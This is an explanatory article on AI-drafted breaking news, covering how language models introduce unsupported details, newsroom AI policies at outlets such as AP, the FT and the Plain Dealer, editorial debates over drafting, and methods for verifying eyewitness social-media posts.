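# Human Editing of AI-Drafted Breaking News

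## What an AI-drafted breaking story is

An AI-drafted breaking story is a news report about an ongoing event, with a first draft written by a generative language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The newsroom gives the model social-media posts, official statements, transcripts, or wire copy (reports that agencies such as AP, Reuters and AFP sell to newsrooms) to work from. An editor usually then reads the draft and decides what to do with it. The term "AI draft" covers any news text that began this way, however much a person changed it later.

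In an invented example, someone posts a video of smoke above a railway station at 14:02. Within five minutes, forty more posts mention the station. Some include the word "explosion", one reports two deaths, and many only repeat the first video. Monitoring software groups the posts because they share a place, a time and a few words, and it alerts the newsroom. An editor passes the group to a language model and asks it for four paragraphs in house style. The draft arrives in under half a minute, with a headline, a casualty figure, a sentence about cancelled trains and a statement that police have cordoned off the area. A rival site has already published the story. The editor has perhaps three minutes to notice, among other things, that none of the source posts (the posts that the draft uses as evidence) mentioned a cordon.

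### Where the cordon came from

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Any posts an editor supplies become part of that text and sharply raise the probability of the names, places and numbers in them. Without the posts, the model could not produce anything useful about the station, because its training ended before the smoke appeared.

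The probability of a draft with tokens w₁ to wₙ, given a set of inputs S, is the product of the terms p(wᵢ | S, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). No term in that product represents whether a statement is true or whether S contains it. The probabilities also reflect the model's training text, which includes many news reports, and reports of explosions at stations very often mention a cordon. A cordon is therefore a likely continuation even when no post supports it, and it reads the same as the supported facts. Developers train models to stay within supplied material, which makes such additions rarer but does not rule them out.

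A quote, name, number or event that appears in none of the inputs is a fabrication. Researchers more often use the wider term "hallucination", which Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, define as fluent text that is factually wrong or unfaithful to its source. They checked 100 published articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second, typically an invented quote, a wrong statistic or a misdated event. These were newspaper articles of all kinds, not breaking stories drafted from posts, and any editing they received before publication had missed the mistakes.

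### Why breaking news is hard for any writer

People get breaking news wrong even when no software is involved. In January 2011, after a gunman shot the US congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in Arizona, the public broadcaster NPR wrongly reported that she had died. Other national outlets ran the same false report within minutes.

Early accounts conflict because witnesses saw different parts of the event or heard about it from someone else. A casualty count that was right at 14:10 can be wrong at 14:25, and if the posts reach the model without their timestamps, nothing in the input shows which count is newer. Official confirmation comes late because police and hospitals check before they speak and try to reach families first. But alerts and search results favour whoever publishes early, so a newsroom that waits for the police statement loses readers.

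Agreement between reports can mislead as badly as conflict. Corroboration means support for a claim from a source that did not get it from the first source. Forty posts repeating one video provide no corroboration, and neither do articles that copy one another. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of how duplicated news misleads language models, distinguishes several ways one article can depend on another, including wire copy, syndication, aggregation and sharing between papers with the same owner. Two of its authors independently labelled 100 pairs of articles. They agreed on whether a real dependence existed in all 100 cases, and on the exact label in 84. This is encouraging evidence that people can recognise a copy when they have two full articles in front of them, but an editor with forty-one short posts and three minutes has a much harder job.

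### Drafting is not summarising

Much of the research on AI errors in news concerns summaries, and summarising a finished story is easier than drafting a new one. The finished story has already been reported and edited, and it contains every fact the summary needs, so anyone who doubts a line can check it against the original. In 2024, for example, Newsweek had a tool that turned its published articles into video clips of 30 to 90 seconds, and a video editor reviewed each one.

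A draft made from source posts has no such original. A person or a system must decide which posts belong to the event, which to believe and whom to credit. Unlike a summary of a sound article, the draft can follow its inputs perfectly and still be false, because the post about two deaths was false. Error rates from summary studies therefore give some indication of how often models add or distort details, but not of how often they pass on a rumour.

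### From templates to generated text

Automated news is older than language models. In 2014 AP began to automate its company earnings reports. Software put figures from a data feed into prewritten sentences, which let AP go from covering about 300 companies a quarter to more than 3,000. A wrong figure in the feed produced a wrong story, but the template could not add a detail that nobody had written into it. Such text still appears. Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran AI detectors on articles from local outlets for *Echoes of Automation*, and some of the flagged broadcast and radio items looked like old-fashioned templates, such as weather forecasts.

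During the 2010s, newsrooms also began using software that monitors social media for signs of an event. Dataminr sold such alerts, and Reuters built its own system, Tracer, which grouped posts on Twitter and estimated how newsworthy and credible each group was. Journalists still wrote the stories that these tools found.

Generative drafting spread from 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Newsweek was an early and fairly open case, announcing a permissive policy in September 2023. By April 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Newsweek is making generative AI a fixture in its newsroom* (2024), it was hiring for a Live News desk whose reporters would use AI to produce several stories a day on subjects from crime to celebrities. Its executive editor said that AI tools had written no published story, but a spokesperson then clarified that 5% of stories used AI for drafting. Both statements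 can be true if "written" refers to the final text and "drafting" to an early version. This ambiguity is a good reason to define an AI draft by its origin.

The British regional publisher Newsquest used AI drafting on a larger scale, with safer source material. In May 2024 it had 14 "AI-assisted" reporters who together published more than 3,000 AI-generated articles a month, or about ten per reporter each working day, the trade site Journalism.co.uk reported in *What can generative AI actually do for ordinary journalists?* (2024). The reporters entered notes from trusted sources and a word count, and the tool returned a draft, which an editor and the AI system each checked. The stated aim was to spare other reporters from writing up press releases. Notes from a trusted source are very different from forty posts by strangers, so Newsquest's experience applies only partly to breaking news.

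Large outlets have since taken different approaches. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* describes a one-month pilot that Business Insider started in December 2025, with AI-generated stories under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk". Human editors oversaw the stories, which included politics briefs, obituaries of chief executives and the latest Powerball jackpot. The New York Times allows AI for tasks such as brainstorming headlines but forbids it for writing articles. The Plain Dealer in Cleveland has drawn attention for using AI to draft articles, an example that Pew Research Center's *The Briefing* linked in 2026 to the shrinking of local newsrooms. Some publishers are also trying agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps of the work without a prompt for each. The European group Mediahuis has run one such trial.

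### How common AI drafting is

Russell and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated, which is the best figure available. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

The differences by topic are more relevant to breaking news. The rate was 27.7% for weather, but 5.2% for crime, law and justice and 4.3% for conflict and war. Much breaking news falls under the last two topics, so AI drafts are probably less common in breaking news than in routine copy. This is uncertain because those topics also include trial reports, features and analysis, and the audit did not separate breaking stories from the rest.

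For 2026 the evidence is thinner. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected 1,000 US news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026, and a newer version of Pangram labelled 188 of them AI. That figure is not comparable with the 9.1%, because the sample includes opinion pieces and was used to test detectors, not to estimate how much AI text newspapers publish. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of all web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown faster since January 2025 than before, but most of those pages are not news. The American pattern also does not hold in every country. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), which applied a purpose-built classifier to three Turkish newspapers, put the share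 of AI-rewritten or AI-revised articles at about 2.5% on average between 2023 and January 2026, with no steady rise.

All these counts rely on detectors, which examine the published wording and have no record of who wrote the first version. Desai and colleagues tested general-purpose language models as detectors and found that the leading ones recognised 96–99% of texts that a model had produced alone, but only 77–81% of those where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose. A reporter who feeds notes into a drafting tool produces the second kind of text. The study did not test Pangram on such texts. If Pangram also misses more of them, the 9.1% is too low as a count of AI drafts, though it also includes some stories that a reporter wrote and a model only tidied.

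Surveys measure drafting directly, but they rely on what journalists are willing to report. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists between August and November 2024. While 56% used AI at work every week, only 10% used it at least monthly to generate first drafts of articles, and 16% to generate parts of articles such as headlines.

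More recent surveys show that AI use is spreading, mainly for tasks other than writing. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports on a poll of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by the PR-software company Cision. The share using no AI tools fell from 33% to 21% in a year, and the most common uses were brainstorming, research and transcription. In Australia, Medianet found that 54% of journalists used generative AI in 2026, up from 37% in 2024, again mostly for tasks other than writing content. In Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc*, 38% of respondents in late 2025 said their companies used AI for content creation as well as internally, but the survey had only 40 respondents and "content creation" is a broad term.

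Together, these figures suggest that AI drafting was a minority practice in 2025, accounting for roughly one article in ten in smaller American papers, and that it has probably grown since. None of them measures how much of it is breaking news drafted from social-media posts.

### Who reads the draft, and when

Nor do the figures record whether anyone read the text before the public did. Newsrooms can arrange this in three ways.

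Under *prior review*, a person reads and approves the text before publication, as in Newsquest's editor check. The amount of reading varies considerably. Newsweek's first policy required "three or more journalists" to handle any story that used AI for core work such as writing. In the spring of 2024, the magazine dropped that requirement and kept only the condition that journalists take part at each step.

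Under *later review*, a person reads the text after it is published. In the station example, the mention of the cordon would stay on the website, and in any push alert, until somebody noticed it.

With *automated checks alone*, software or a second model tests the draft and can flag or block it, but no person is scheduled to read it at any stage. Arrangements that combine automated checks with a human reader, such as Newsquest's, do not belong in this category.

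*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) reviews the research and divides editorial authority into the right to decide what gets published, the standing to have one's claims accepted as knowledge, and responsibility for the outcome. Review before publication leaves the decision and the responsibility with the same people. Review after publication separates them, because the system publishes the story and the editor is responsible for it. If the only checks are automated, the news organisation is responsible for sentences that nobody on its staff has read.

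They also argue that authority can move to the model without any change of policy. This can happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. An editor who approves each draft after a ten-second glance is still carrying out prior review as defined here, but the story is still published with the cordon in it.

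## Deciding whether a machine may draft the story

Someone has to decide that a model may write a draft before an editor sees one, and large news organisations make much of this decision in advance, through written policies. *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (Lohn and Simon, 2025) quotes the Financial Times's internal rules. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) compares Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian. *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (MediaPost, 2026) summarises the rules AP revised in July. *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (The Spokesman-Review) describes the practice at the Plain Dealer in Cleveland, whose website is Cleveland.com. The comparison below covers these organisations and Business Insider's pilot.

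| Outlet | May AI draft a story? | Other permitted uses | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | No | Summaries, captions, image descriptions, translations | A panel considers each new use |
| AP | Not among its listed uses | Early research, transcription, translation, headlines, story summaries | A journalist reviews all output |
| Guardian | Not among its listed uses | Image descriptions, transcription, analysis of parliamentary documents | A senior editor gives explicit permission |
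| BBC | Only by rewriting existing local stories in house style | Summaries, translation | A journalist approves each story |
| Reuters | Financial alerts | Analysis of market data and company press releases | A journalist verifies before publication |
| Plain Dealer | Short suburban stories, from reporters' notes or press releases | Transcription, story leads, headlines | An editor and the reporter review |
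| Business Insider (pilot) | Politics briefs, chief executives' obituaries, lottery results | Short newsletters | Human editors oversee |

### What the policies allow

Most of these newsrooms use AI on material that a journalist has already produced. At the FT, only staff may report and write the journalism, and AI may produce only "secondary" content around it. Anyone who wants to use AI in a new way submits the proposal to an AI Use Case Panel, which decides whether to approve it and advises on disclosure. One manager described some lines as "orange, rather than red", and in those cases the paper prefers to run small experiments.

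The FT's limits on AI use have been changing. Lohn and Simon say in one place that a person reviews the bullet-point summaries on FT articles, and in another that the summaries are published without review. A change in progress may explain the contradiction, since managers told them in mid-2025 that the FT was about to end human review of one reader-facing feature. The study is also an insider's account, as Lohn was the FT's product director for AI and the 12 people interviewed were mostly managers and senior staff. One interviewee doubted that more than a couple of hundred of the company's 3,500 employees had read its guidance on responsible AI use.

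The Associated Press (AP) has loosened its rules in steps. In 2023 it told staff not to create publishable content with ChatGPT and to treat any generative tool's output as "unvetted source material". America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* reports that in 2024 AP began experiments such as translating stories into Spanish, on condition that they started with an AP journalist's work and an AP journalist edited the result. The July 2026 list is longer, but people still handle original reporting, source verification, fact-checking and editorial judgement. *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI*, a media roundup by White (2026), lists an AP announcement of updated standards in October, which may concern the same revision.

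The 2023 wording comes close to banning AI drafts of breaking news. If model output counts as an unvetted source, the draft about the railway station adds another unvetted source to the posts it was based on. The editor would have to trace every sentence to a better source before using it, which could easily take longer than writing four paragraphs from scratch. News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust* nevertheless describes an experimental AP assistant, separate from the agency's publishing system, that can produce "write-throughs", which are updated versions of developing stories. AP also has a commercial reason for caution, because many of the businesses it serves do not want generative AI in their news.

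Reuters, the fastest, uses tools that process market data and company press releases to publish some financial alerts in six to eight seconds, and it still requires journalists to verify AI-generated claims first. Six seconds is enough to compare one figure with one line of a press release, and an earnings alert may contain little else. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi point out that traders spot a wrong figure almost immediately, while mistakes in political reporting can go unnoticed for months. The Reuters system therefore provides little evidence that anyone could check a paragraph about a shooting that quickly.

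Business Insider's pilot was meant for quick stories that would interest readers but to which more reporting would not "add a ton of value", its editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told TheWrap. Powerball numbers fit this criterion well, but obituaries do not, because falsely reporting a death, as NPR did with Gabrielle Giffords, is among the worst mistakes a newsroom can make.

The New York Times treats the published article as a "red line" for AI writing and is stricter still with freelancers. Futurism's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning About AI Use* quotes a policy that bars them from using generative tools even to clean up or rephrase their prose. Staff have separate guidelines, which makes sense if the paper can supervise its reporters' tools but sees only a freelancer's finished copy.

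General codes are less help in deciding which stories a machine may draft. NHPR (2026), the public radio station in New Hampshire, requires human review of all AI-generated information, including material for internal use. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) makes journalists responsible for everything they publish, but allows unreviewed output such as chatbot answers if the tool has safeguards and editors monitor it. Noveck (2026) reports in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* that the Society of Professional Journalists is revising its unenforceable ethics code for the first time in 12 years, with AI as the first reason.

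Comparisons like this go out of date quickly. The Guardian's rules changed in March 2026, after Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi had finished their research. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a review of studies, warns that research moves more slowly than policy, which moves more slowly than the technology.

### Tests for a story

Most of these policies sort AI use by task, for example by allowing translation but not article writing. An editor looking at forty-one posts about a railway station has to judge whether a machine may draft that particular story. The following tests for making that judgment are inferred from the outlets' choices and are not any newsroom's own wording.

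One consideration is how much a wrong sentence could harm a named person. FT managers weigh the risk of failure when they decide how to handle an AI feature, and the same reasoning applies to story topics. A wrong lottery number is embarrassing and might lead a reader to throw away a winning ticket, but a wrong name in a crime story can get someone fired or put them in danger, and the correction will not reach everyone who saw the mistake.

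The facts also need to be unlikely to change. Press releases and lottery draws cover things already announced or finished, so a draft about them will probably still be correct in an hour. A draft about an ongoing event can become outdated while the editor is reading it.

The decision also depends on the quality of the inputs. The Plain Dealer's editor, Chris Quinn, says "We don't trust the AI for any original stuff", and his tool receives notes from the paper's own reporters or a press release. AP's 2024 rule also required an AP journalist's work to come first. An official statement can be wrong, but the newsroom knows who made it and can call them, which may not be true of a stranger's post.

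Many outlets allow AI summaries and house-style rewrites because editors can easily check them against the original. For a breaking story, a practical test is whether one person has time to trace each name, number and quote to a document the newsroom already has.

The last consideration is whether anyone is reporting independently. Heller's criterion assumes that a reporter would add little, which is fair for a lottery draw. In a breaking story, though, a phone call is often the only way to learn that the posts are wrong. Ten outlets that draft from the same posts without calling anyone do not corroborate one another.

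The more harm a mistake could do, the better the inputs and the checking have to be, so an editor cannot decide just by counting how many tests a story passes or fails. Four common types of story show how the tests conflict.

**A weather warning** is the easiest case, provided the machine drafts from the warning itself. The weather service specifies the area, severity and expiry time, so an editor can check all three against the original in under a minute, and the story names no one. Someone still has to make that check, because people can come to harm if the draft gives the wrong county or says flooding is expected when it is only possible. A fill-in template may be safer here than a language model. Storm damage is a separate story, and its inputs are much less reliable.

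Whether a machine may draft a story about a **road closure** depends on who announced the closure. A notice from the highways authority is nearly as safe as the weather warning, although it goes out of date faster and the reopening may not be announced. If the closure is known only from posts about a crash, the draft will tend to include a cause and casualties as well. In that case, it is safest for a model to draft only which road has closed and where the diversion goes, once someone has confirmed those details, and for a person to write anything about who was hurt or at fault.

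**A shooting with an unnamed suspect** should go to a human writer. Police may not know the name or may be withholding it, while people online often post guesses without necessarily labeling them as guesses. Telling the model to leave out names is not enough, since a street, an employer or a car can also identify someone. The number of victims is likely to change too. The possible harm is just as great after the police publish a statement, and somebody still needs to ask them about what they left out, even though a draft based only on that statement is closer to the press-release rewrites that the Plain Dealer allows. AI can transcribe the press conference in the meantime.

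**An election result** can do serious public damage if it is reported wrongly, but it may still be better suited to machine drafting than the crash because the inputs can be excellent. Election officials publish counts as structured data, and AP sells both counts and race calls, which are its judgements that a candidate has won. Once the newsroom has a call or an official declaration, a person can quickly check the names and a handful of numbers. The call itself must not come from the model. A candidate who leads when 40% of the votes have been counted may still lose, and a draft can report that lead correctly but leave readers thinking the race is over.

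### Quinn's case for drafting

These tests assume that a reporter is available to write the stories that fail. Quinn's argument starts from a shortage of reporters. In a column on 14 February 2026, he described a recent graduate who withdrew from a reporting fellowship after learning that she or he would file notes to an AI tool and do no writing. Quinn thought this was a pity, and argued that the paper had in effect given each reporter an extra working day a week by taking writing out of their workloads.

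His newsroom had about 400 people in the late 1990s and now has 71. It closed most of its outlying bureaus more than a decade ago, but AI drafting has let it restore some coverage of Lorain, Lake and Geauga counties. Reporters there gather notes and quotes, and an editor prompts the model to turn them into a story. People then check the story. Reporters can use the time saved for things a model cannot do, such as inviting a mayor or a police chief to coffee.

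The column drew harsh criticism. Lionel Barber, a former editor of the Financial Times, called the idea "beyond dumb", and Philip Lewis of HuffPost wrote that an editor who encouraged it should resign. The Axios reporter Sam Allard defended the applicant for wanting to be a journalist. A staff member at the paper said that AI stories had minimal guardrails despite claims of thorough editing. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every story, and both accounts could be true if some of those reviews are quick.

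The extra day is Quinn's own estimate, and at least part of the time saved seems to go into producing more stories. He expects the reporters covering those counties to file four stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that allows two hours per story, including the reporting, which leaves little time to meet with mayors.

The experience of one of his reporters, Hannah Drown, is more persuasive, but it supports two different uses of AI. A tool that scans transcripts of school board meetings alerted her to overcrowding at a high school. She wrote that story herself, and it led to a larger feature on a fast-growing farming community. Later, she filed notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers, and the rewrite desk used AI to turn them into a 600-word story. The school story is good evidence for using AI to find leads, but only the cruisers story is evidence about drafting, and Drown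 had already collected the facts for it.

Quinn's best argument is that AI drafts can help cover neglected places. For a township council meeting, the realistic alternative to an AI draft may be no report, so even a dull 300 words is a gain if it is accurate. The Spokesman-Review also quotes Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute, who called the project "an interesting and valuable experiment" but warned that most people say they prefer news written by humans.

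The argument is weaker for breaking news drafted from social media. Lorain County has Drown, who grew up there. A newsroom that drafts from posts about a town where it has no reporter may have nobody who would notice a wrong street name, and it fails the test of independent reporting in the places the argument is meant to help. Nick Diakopoulos of Northwestern University said that AI tools struggle to judge how credible a source is and what matters to a particular community. In Cleveland, a reporter can make both judgements, but for an uncovered town the newsroom would have to rely on the model or on an editor who has never been there.

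### The quarrel at AP

AP staff were soon having the same argument, according to internal Slack messages that Tani (2026) reported in early March in *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP*. Aimee Rinehart, the agency's senior product manager for AI, had written that the Plain Dealer's owner was first, that other companies would follow and that "Resistance is futile". She suggested that reporters could go to events, collect quotes and have a model write the story. She added that many editors would prefer an AI-written article to a human-written one, because reporting and writing are separate skills and few people have both.

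One AP reporter answered that such disdain for human writing was insulting and that clear writing was part of the "lifeblood of journalism". Another staff member felt that the people promoting these tools lived in a different reality from those who do the reporting. AP said the exchange between staff in different departments did not reflect its overall position.

Rinehart had a point about division of labour. American newspapers used to run rewrite desks, where a journalist took a call from a reporter in the field and turned the notes into prose, and nobody thought the reporter was a fraud. But the rewrite journalist could interrupt to ask who had seen the gunman. A model can also produce questions if someone asks it to, but one set up to return finished paragraphs usually won't. At the Plain Dealer, the editor who runs the desk has to ask those questions.

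Her claim about editors is harder to weigh because it rests on what some of them told her. It may well be true, since clean copy is more pleasant to edit. But a vague or tangled sentence in a reporter's draft is often a sign that the reporter was unsure, and editors learn to stop there. AI drafts read smoothly throughout, even in the parts that are unsupported.

Tani thought that Rinehart had picked one of the most difficult and least useful applications of AI. He thought news companies should focus on tools that let journalists do what they otherwise could not, such as searching foreign-language news or summarising hundreds of podcasts. Executives often disagree. Mathias Döpfner, whose company Axel Springer owns Business Insider, has told staff that news organisations that do not embrace AI will almost certainly fail.

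### What drafting is for

The AP reporter's complaint was partly about respect. There are also practical reasons for a person to write the first account, and they apply to some stories more than others.

Reporters find out what is missing from a story partly by writing it. Someone who starts to type that police have cordoned off the station has to ask who said so, and then discovers that nobody did. An editor reading the same sentence in a finished draft has less reason to stop. *On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar point from a Dutch technology journalist, who said that giving a model 30 pages to summarise leaves it the thinking, which is the journalist's job. He was talking about reading documents, and the study did not test whether people who write a story themselves catch more gaps. Drown says that she still outlines each story and decides what the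 news is, so she has done some of that thinking before the model starts. A weather warning requires hardly any of this thinking.

A first account also shapes the ones that follow it. If the first version calls the smoke an explosion, the update will probably start from that word, and so may other newsrooms working from the first report. A model favours likely continuations, so it will tend to write the usual opening for that kind of event, even though the news may be what was unusual about this one. Diakopoulos lists choosing a story's main takeaway among the tasks AI does poorly. People also choose bad frames, and a reporter in a hurry may adopt the one in the police press release. With little extra work, a newsroom could leave this decision to a person by having the editor write the headline and first sentence and letting the model draft only the rest.

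Training beginners is a harder problem. A Plain Dealer staff member worried that the tools would deprive younger journalists of practice. The short, simple, easily checked stories that pass the tests best are also the ones on which beginners have traditionally learned to write, so a newsroom that follows the tests carefully will lose much of the work it uses to train them. Quinn's model does teach people to gather facts and cultivate sources, but it is unclear whether they can then recognise a bad paragraph, having written few of their own. They will need that skill if their job is to review AI drafts. The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is one student paper's answer. It forbids using AI for drafting and even for copy-editing, and treats undisclosed AI text as plagiarism.

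### Who controls the change

Dodds and colleagues are more hopeful about journalists' authority. Between May and August 2023 they interviewed 13 journalists, editors and managers from Dutch organisations including the public broadcaster NOS, the news agency ANP and the newspaper NRC. They concluded that journalists were managing a "controlled change" rather than resisting AI or passively accepting it. The journalists wrote guidelines that they expected to revise, tried tools out to see whether they were needed, and examined what the tools did badly. In this account, journalists keep their professional authority by supervising the machine's work.

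The study is small and relies on self-reports, often from people in charge. The phrase "controlled change" came from an editor-in-chief, so the central concept is partly management's description of its own conduct. The researchers did not watch anyone work or compare drafts. The interviews took place within nine months of ChatGPT's release, when these newsrooms were mostly testing transcription, summaries and article ideas. One journalist was already pasting links into a tool to get a quick recap of the previous night in Ukraine, which is close to AI drafting of breaking news. The findings are better evidence of how newsrooms approached AI before much was at stake than of what happens once an editor expects four stories a day.

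By 2026 journalists did not always decide whether to use AI. One Plain Dealer employee said their annual performance review faulted them for using AI too little, although they had made an effort. In *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?*, an essay for the Reuters Institute, Swedish researcher and media executive Agnes Stenbom Swedling explains how human supervision can become nominal. She imagines two newsrooms, both of which could truthfully say that a human is involved. In the first, AI agents collect company filings, write the earnings stories and publish them, while journalists are there mainly to take the blame. In her alternative, agents write the baseline reports and flag odd patterns, and reporters decide what is significant and interview people.

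Some journalists have stopped relying on company policies for protection, because their employer can rewrite them. At The Daily News in Longview, Washington, the union asked for contract language reserving reporting work for humans. The owner, Lee Enterprises, refused, saying it needed the flexibility to change its AI rules later, according to the union's statement, *Lee Enterprises Seeks 'Flexibility' to Soften Stance Against Deepfakes*. The reporters' performance goals already required them to use company-approved AI tools. Their national union says more than 50 of its contracts now directly address AI use.

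## Selecting and verifying social-media sources

When a newsroom lets a model draft a story, someone still has to choose the posts it will work from. In the station example, the editor had forty-one posts from monitoring software. A bad post is easier to catch before drafting than in a smooth AI draft. The model can turn "my cousin's mate says two dead??" into "Two people have died, according to social media reports", which leaves out that the poster heard the claim secondhand.

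### Fixed lists and open searches

A newsroom can follow a fixed list of accounts that it already knows, or it can search every post that a platform makes available.

For *How can AI agents support journalists' work?*, Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila (2025) interviewed 12 journalists, most of whom covered the war in Ukraine. Several relied on the messaging app Telegram because posts appeared there before the wires had the news, but many admitted that their organisations had no standard procedure for vetting such posts. The researchers then built TeleFlash, a tool that followed a list of more than 170 Telegram channels. At six each morning it collected the previous day's messages and kept those that matched keywords such as "Finland" in three languages. An OpenAI model then summarised them, with a link from each point to the original post, which the journalists had insisted on.

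A list of accounts keeps out most of the noise, and editors can look up each account's history. But if nobody on the list is near an event, the newsroom learns of it only when a listed account passes the news on. TeleFlash added further delay by running once a day, though software could run the same check every minute. A list also lets in whatever its members get wrong or repeat from others. TeleFlash did not assess credibility, and the figures it attached to posts, such as views and forwards, measured only how widely they had spread. The pilot provides little evidence about newsroom use, because only 11 of more than 30 invited journalists joined and none left feedback.

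An open search starts from the event. *Reuters Tracer* (Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) describes a Reuters monitoring tool that processed about 12 million tweets a day, roughly 2% of all Twitter traffic. Half were a random sample of public tweets, and the other half came from 376 keywords and 4,993 accounts that Reuters journalists had picked, so even this open search relied partly on a list. The software grouped tweets with similar content and treated a cluster of three or more as a possible event.

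Tracer produced a headline about a fire at Chicago's O'Hare airport 23 minutes before Reuters' first alert. Its headline about an explosion at a SpaceX site came eight minutes before Reuters' alert, but it began with "Awaiting verification", and Reuters may have used some of that time to verify the story. Tracer's coverage was also good. In one week it picked up about 70% of 2,536 headlines from Reuters, AP and CNN.

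The drawback was that Tracer marked about 6,700 clusters a day as potentially newsworthy, while Reuters published about 255 stories. Tracer also gave each cluster a truth score. Among clusters the software had labelled newsworthy, 98% of those it scored as true were true, but this means little because 99% of the whole sample was true. The score did help with stories of local interest, where it raised the share of true clusters from 91% to 96%. When Tracer flagged a new cluster as a rumour, it was right 63% of the time. It caught only 65–75% of the clusters carrying well-known fake stories from the 2016 US election, partly because holders of verified accounts had believed the stories and passed them on.

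Tracer is old software, and a current language model would understand the posts far better, but understanding a post does not establish whether its writer was there. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested models as a first filter on trade-press articles rather than social posts. OpenAI's o3 found 72 of the 75 items people had marked, with seven false alarms. In a week of live use, though, its newsworthiness ratings on a five-point scale were within one point of a reporter's less than half the time. Four of the 20 items the reporter sampled were duplicates, because the system handled each article separately and could not detect when two covered the same thing. That fault would matter a great deal if forty social posts shared one video.

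An open search is therefore useful for alerting editors to a possible event, but it is a poor source of facts. The safest approach is to use the search to direct attention to the station, then draft only from posts that someone has checked. If an account is on the list, checking who is posting takes less time, but someone still has to do the other checks.

### Checking one eyewitness post

Journalists worked out how to check such posts well before language models could write news. In *Verifying User-Generated Content*, a chapter of the *Verification Handbook*, Wardle tells them to assume the content is wrong, then establish whether it is the original, who uploaded it, and when and where it was made. *Verifying Online Information*, from First Draft, a nonprofit that trained journalists, adds the uploader's motive and advises checking the central claim first. At the station, a two-minute call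 to the fire service might settle that claim even if an hour of work on the video could not.

If nobody answers, the editor turns to the video posted at 14:02, which may be a copy. Many people download a video and upload it again as their own, a practice known as scraping, and others share old pictures in good faith. A reverse image search can find earlier appearances of a frame, and a search by date on each network can show which upload came first. In June 2025, Iranian state television aired missile footage on the first day of a conflict with Israel, and RFE/RL traced it to older material using only a basic reverse image search.

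A reverse image search that finds nothing proves less than it used to, because a newly generated image has no earlier copy to find. Detection tools partly make up for this. Dawn's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (2026) describes how AFP fact-checkers found SynthID, an invisible watermark added by Google's image tools, in a widely published picture of a US pilot in Kuwait. The picture also showed him with four fingers on each hand. The watermark is strong evidence of AI use, but its absence doesn't prove that an image is real, because some AI tools don't add it and the mark can be lost.

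Old footage with a new caption is still more common than AI-generated fakes in some counts. Early in the Iran war of 2026, Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) listed at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images. The Brazilian fact-checker Aos Fatos found AI-generated content in 16% of the 619 claims it checked in 2025, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026). Fact-checkers choose what to examine, so neither figure measures how common fakes are overall, but both suggest that an editor who looks only for signs of AI will miss a lot of misleading posts.

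The next step is to check the person who posted it. Wardle suggests looking through the account's earlier posts, its contacts and any linked website, and First Draft (2015) asks whether recent activity explains why this person was there with a camera, perhaps as a tourist or someone who works nearby. Software can now collect and summarise an account's history in seconds. Wardle could treat a blue tick as a sign that Twitter had confirmed who owned an account, but anyone can now buy one on X.

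The aim of this step is to talk to the uploader. Wardle notes that people who did not film a video often admit it when asked directly. An editor can send a message through the platform, but a voice call is better because it gives the uploader less time to invent answers and the editor more room for follow-up questions.

A video's upload time gives only the latest time it could have been filmed. Wardle counts the date among the hardest things to verify. To narrow it down, an editor can ask for the original file, which may contain the date and camera model, and compare the weather in the video with local records. It also helps to find a second video of the same event, such as smoke filmed from another street, or a departure board in the background.

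Software has helped most with checking location. Maps, satellite pictures and street-level photographs let editors match a roofline or a shop sign from their desk, and a language model that accepts images can suggest where to look. The comparison can also expose a fake. In March 2026 the Tehran Times posted a satellite image that supposedly showed a destroyed US radar in Qatar. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that researchers had found it was an altered Google Earth picture, taken the year before, of a base in Bahrain, partly because a row of cars was parked in exactly the same positions. Matching is harder where the maps are out of date or an explosion has changed the buildings, but a reporter who knows the area may recognise the place immediately.

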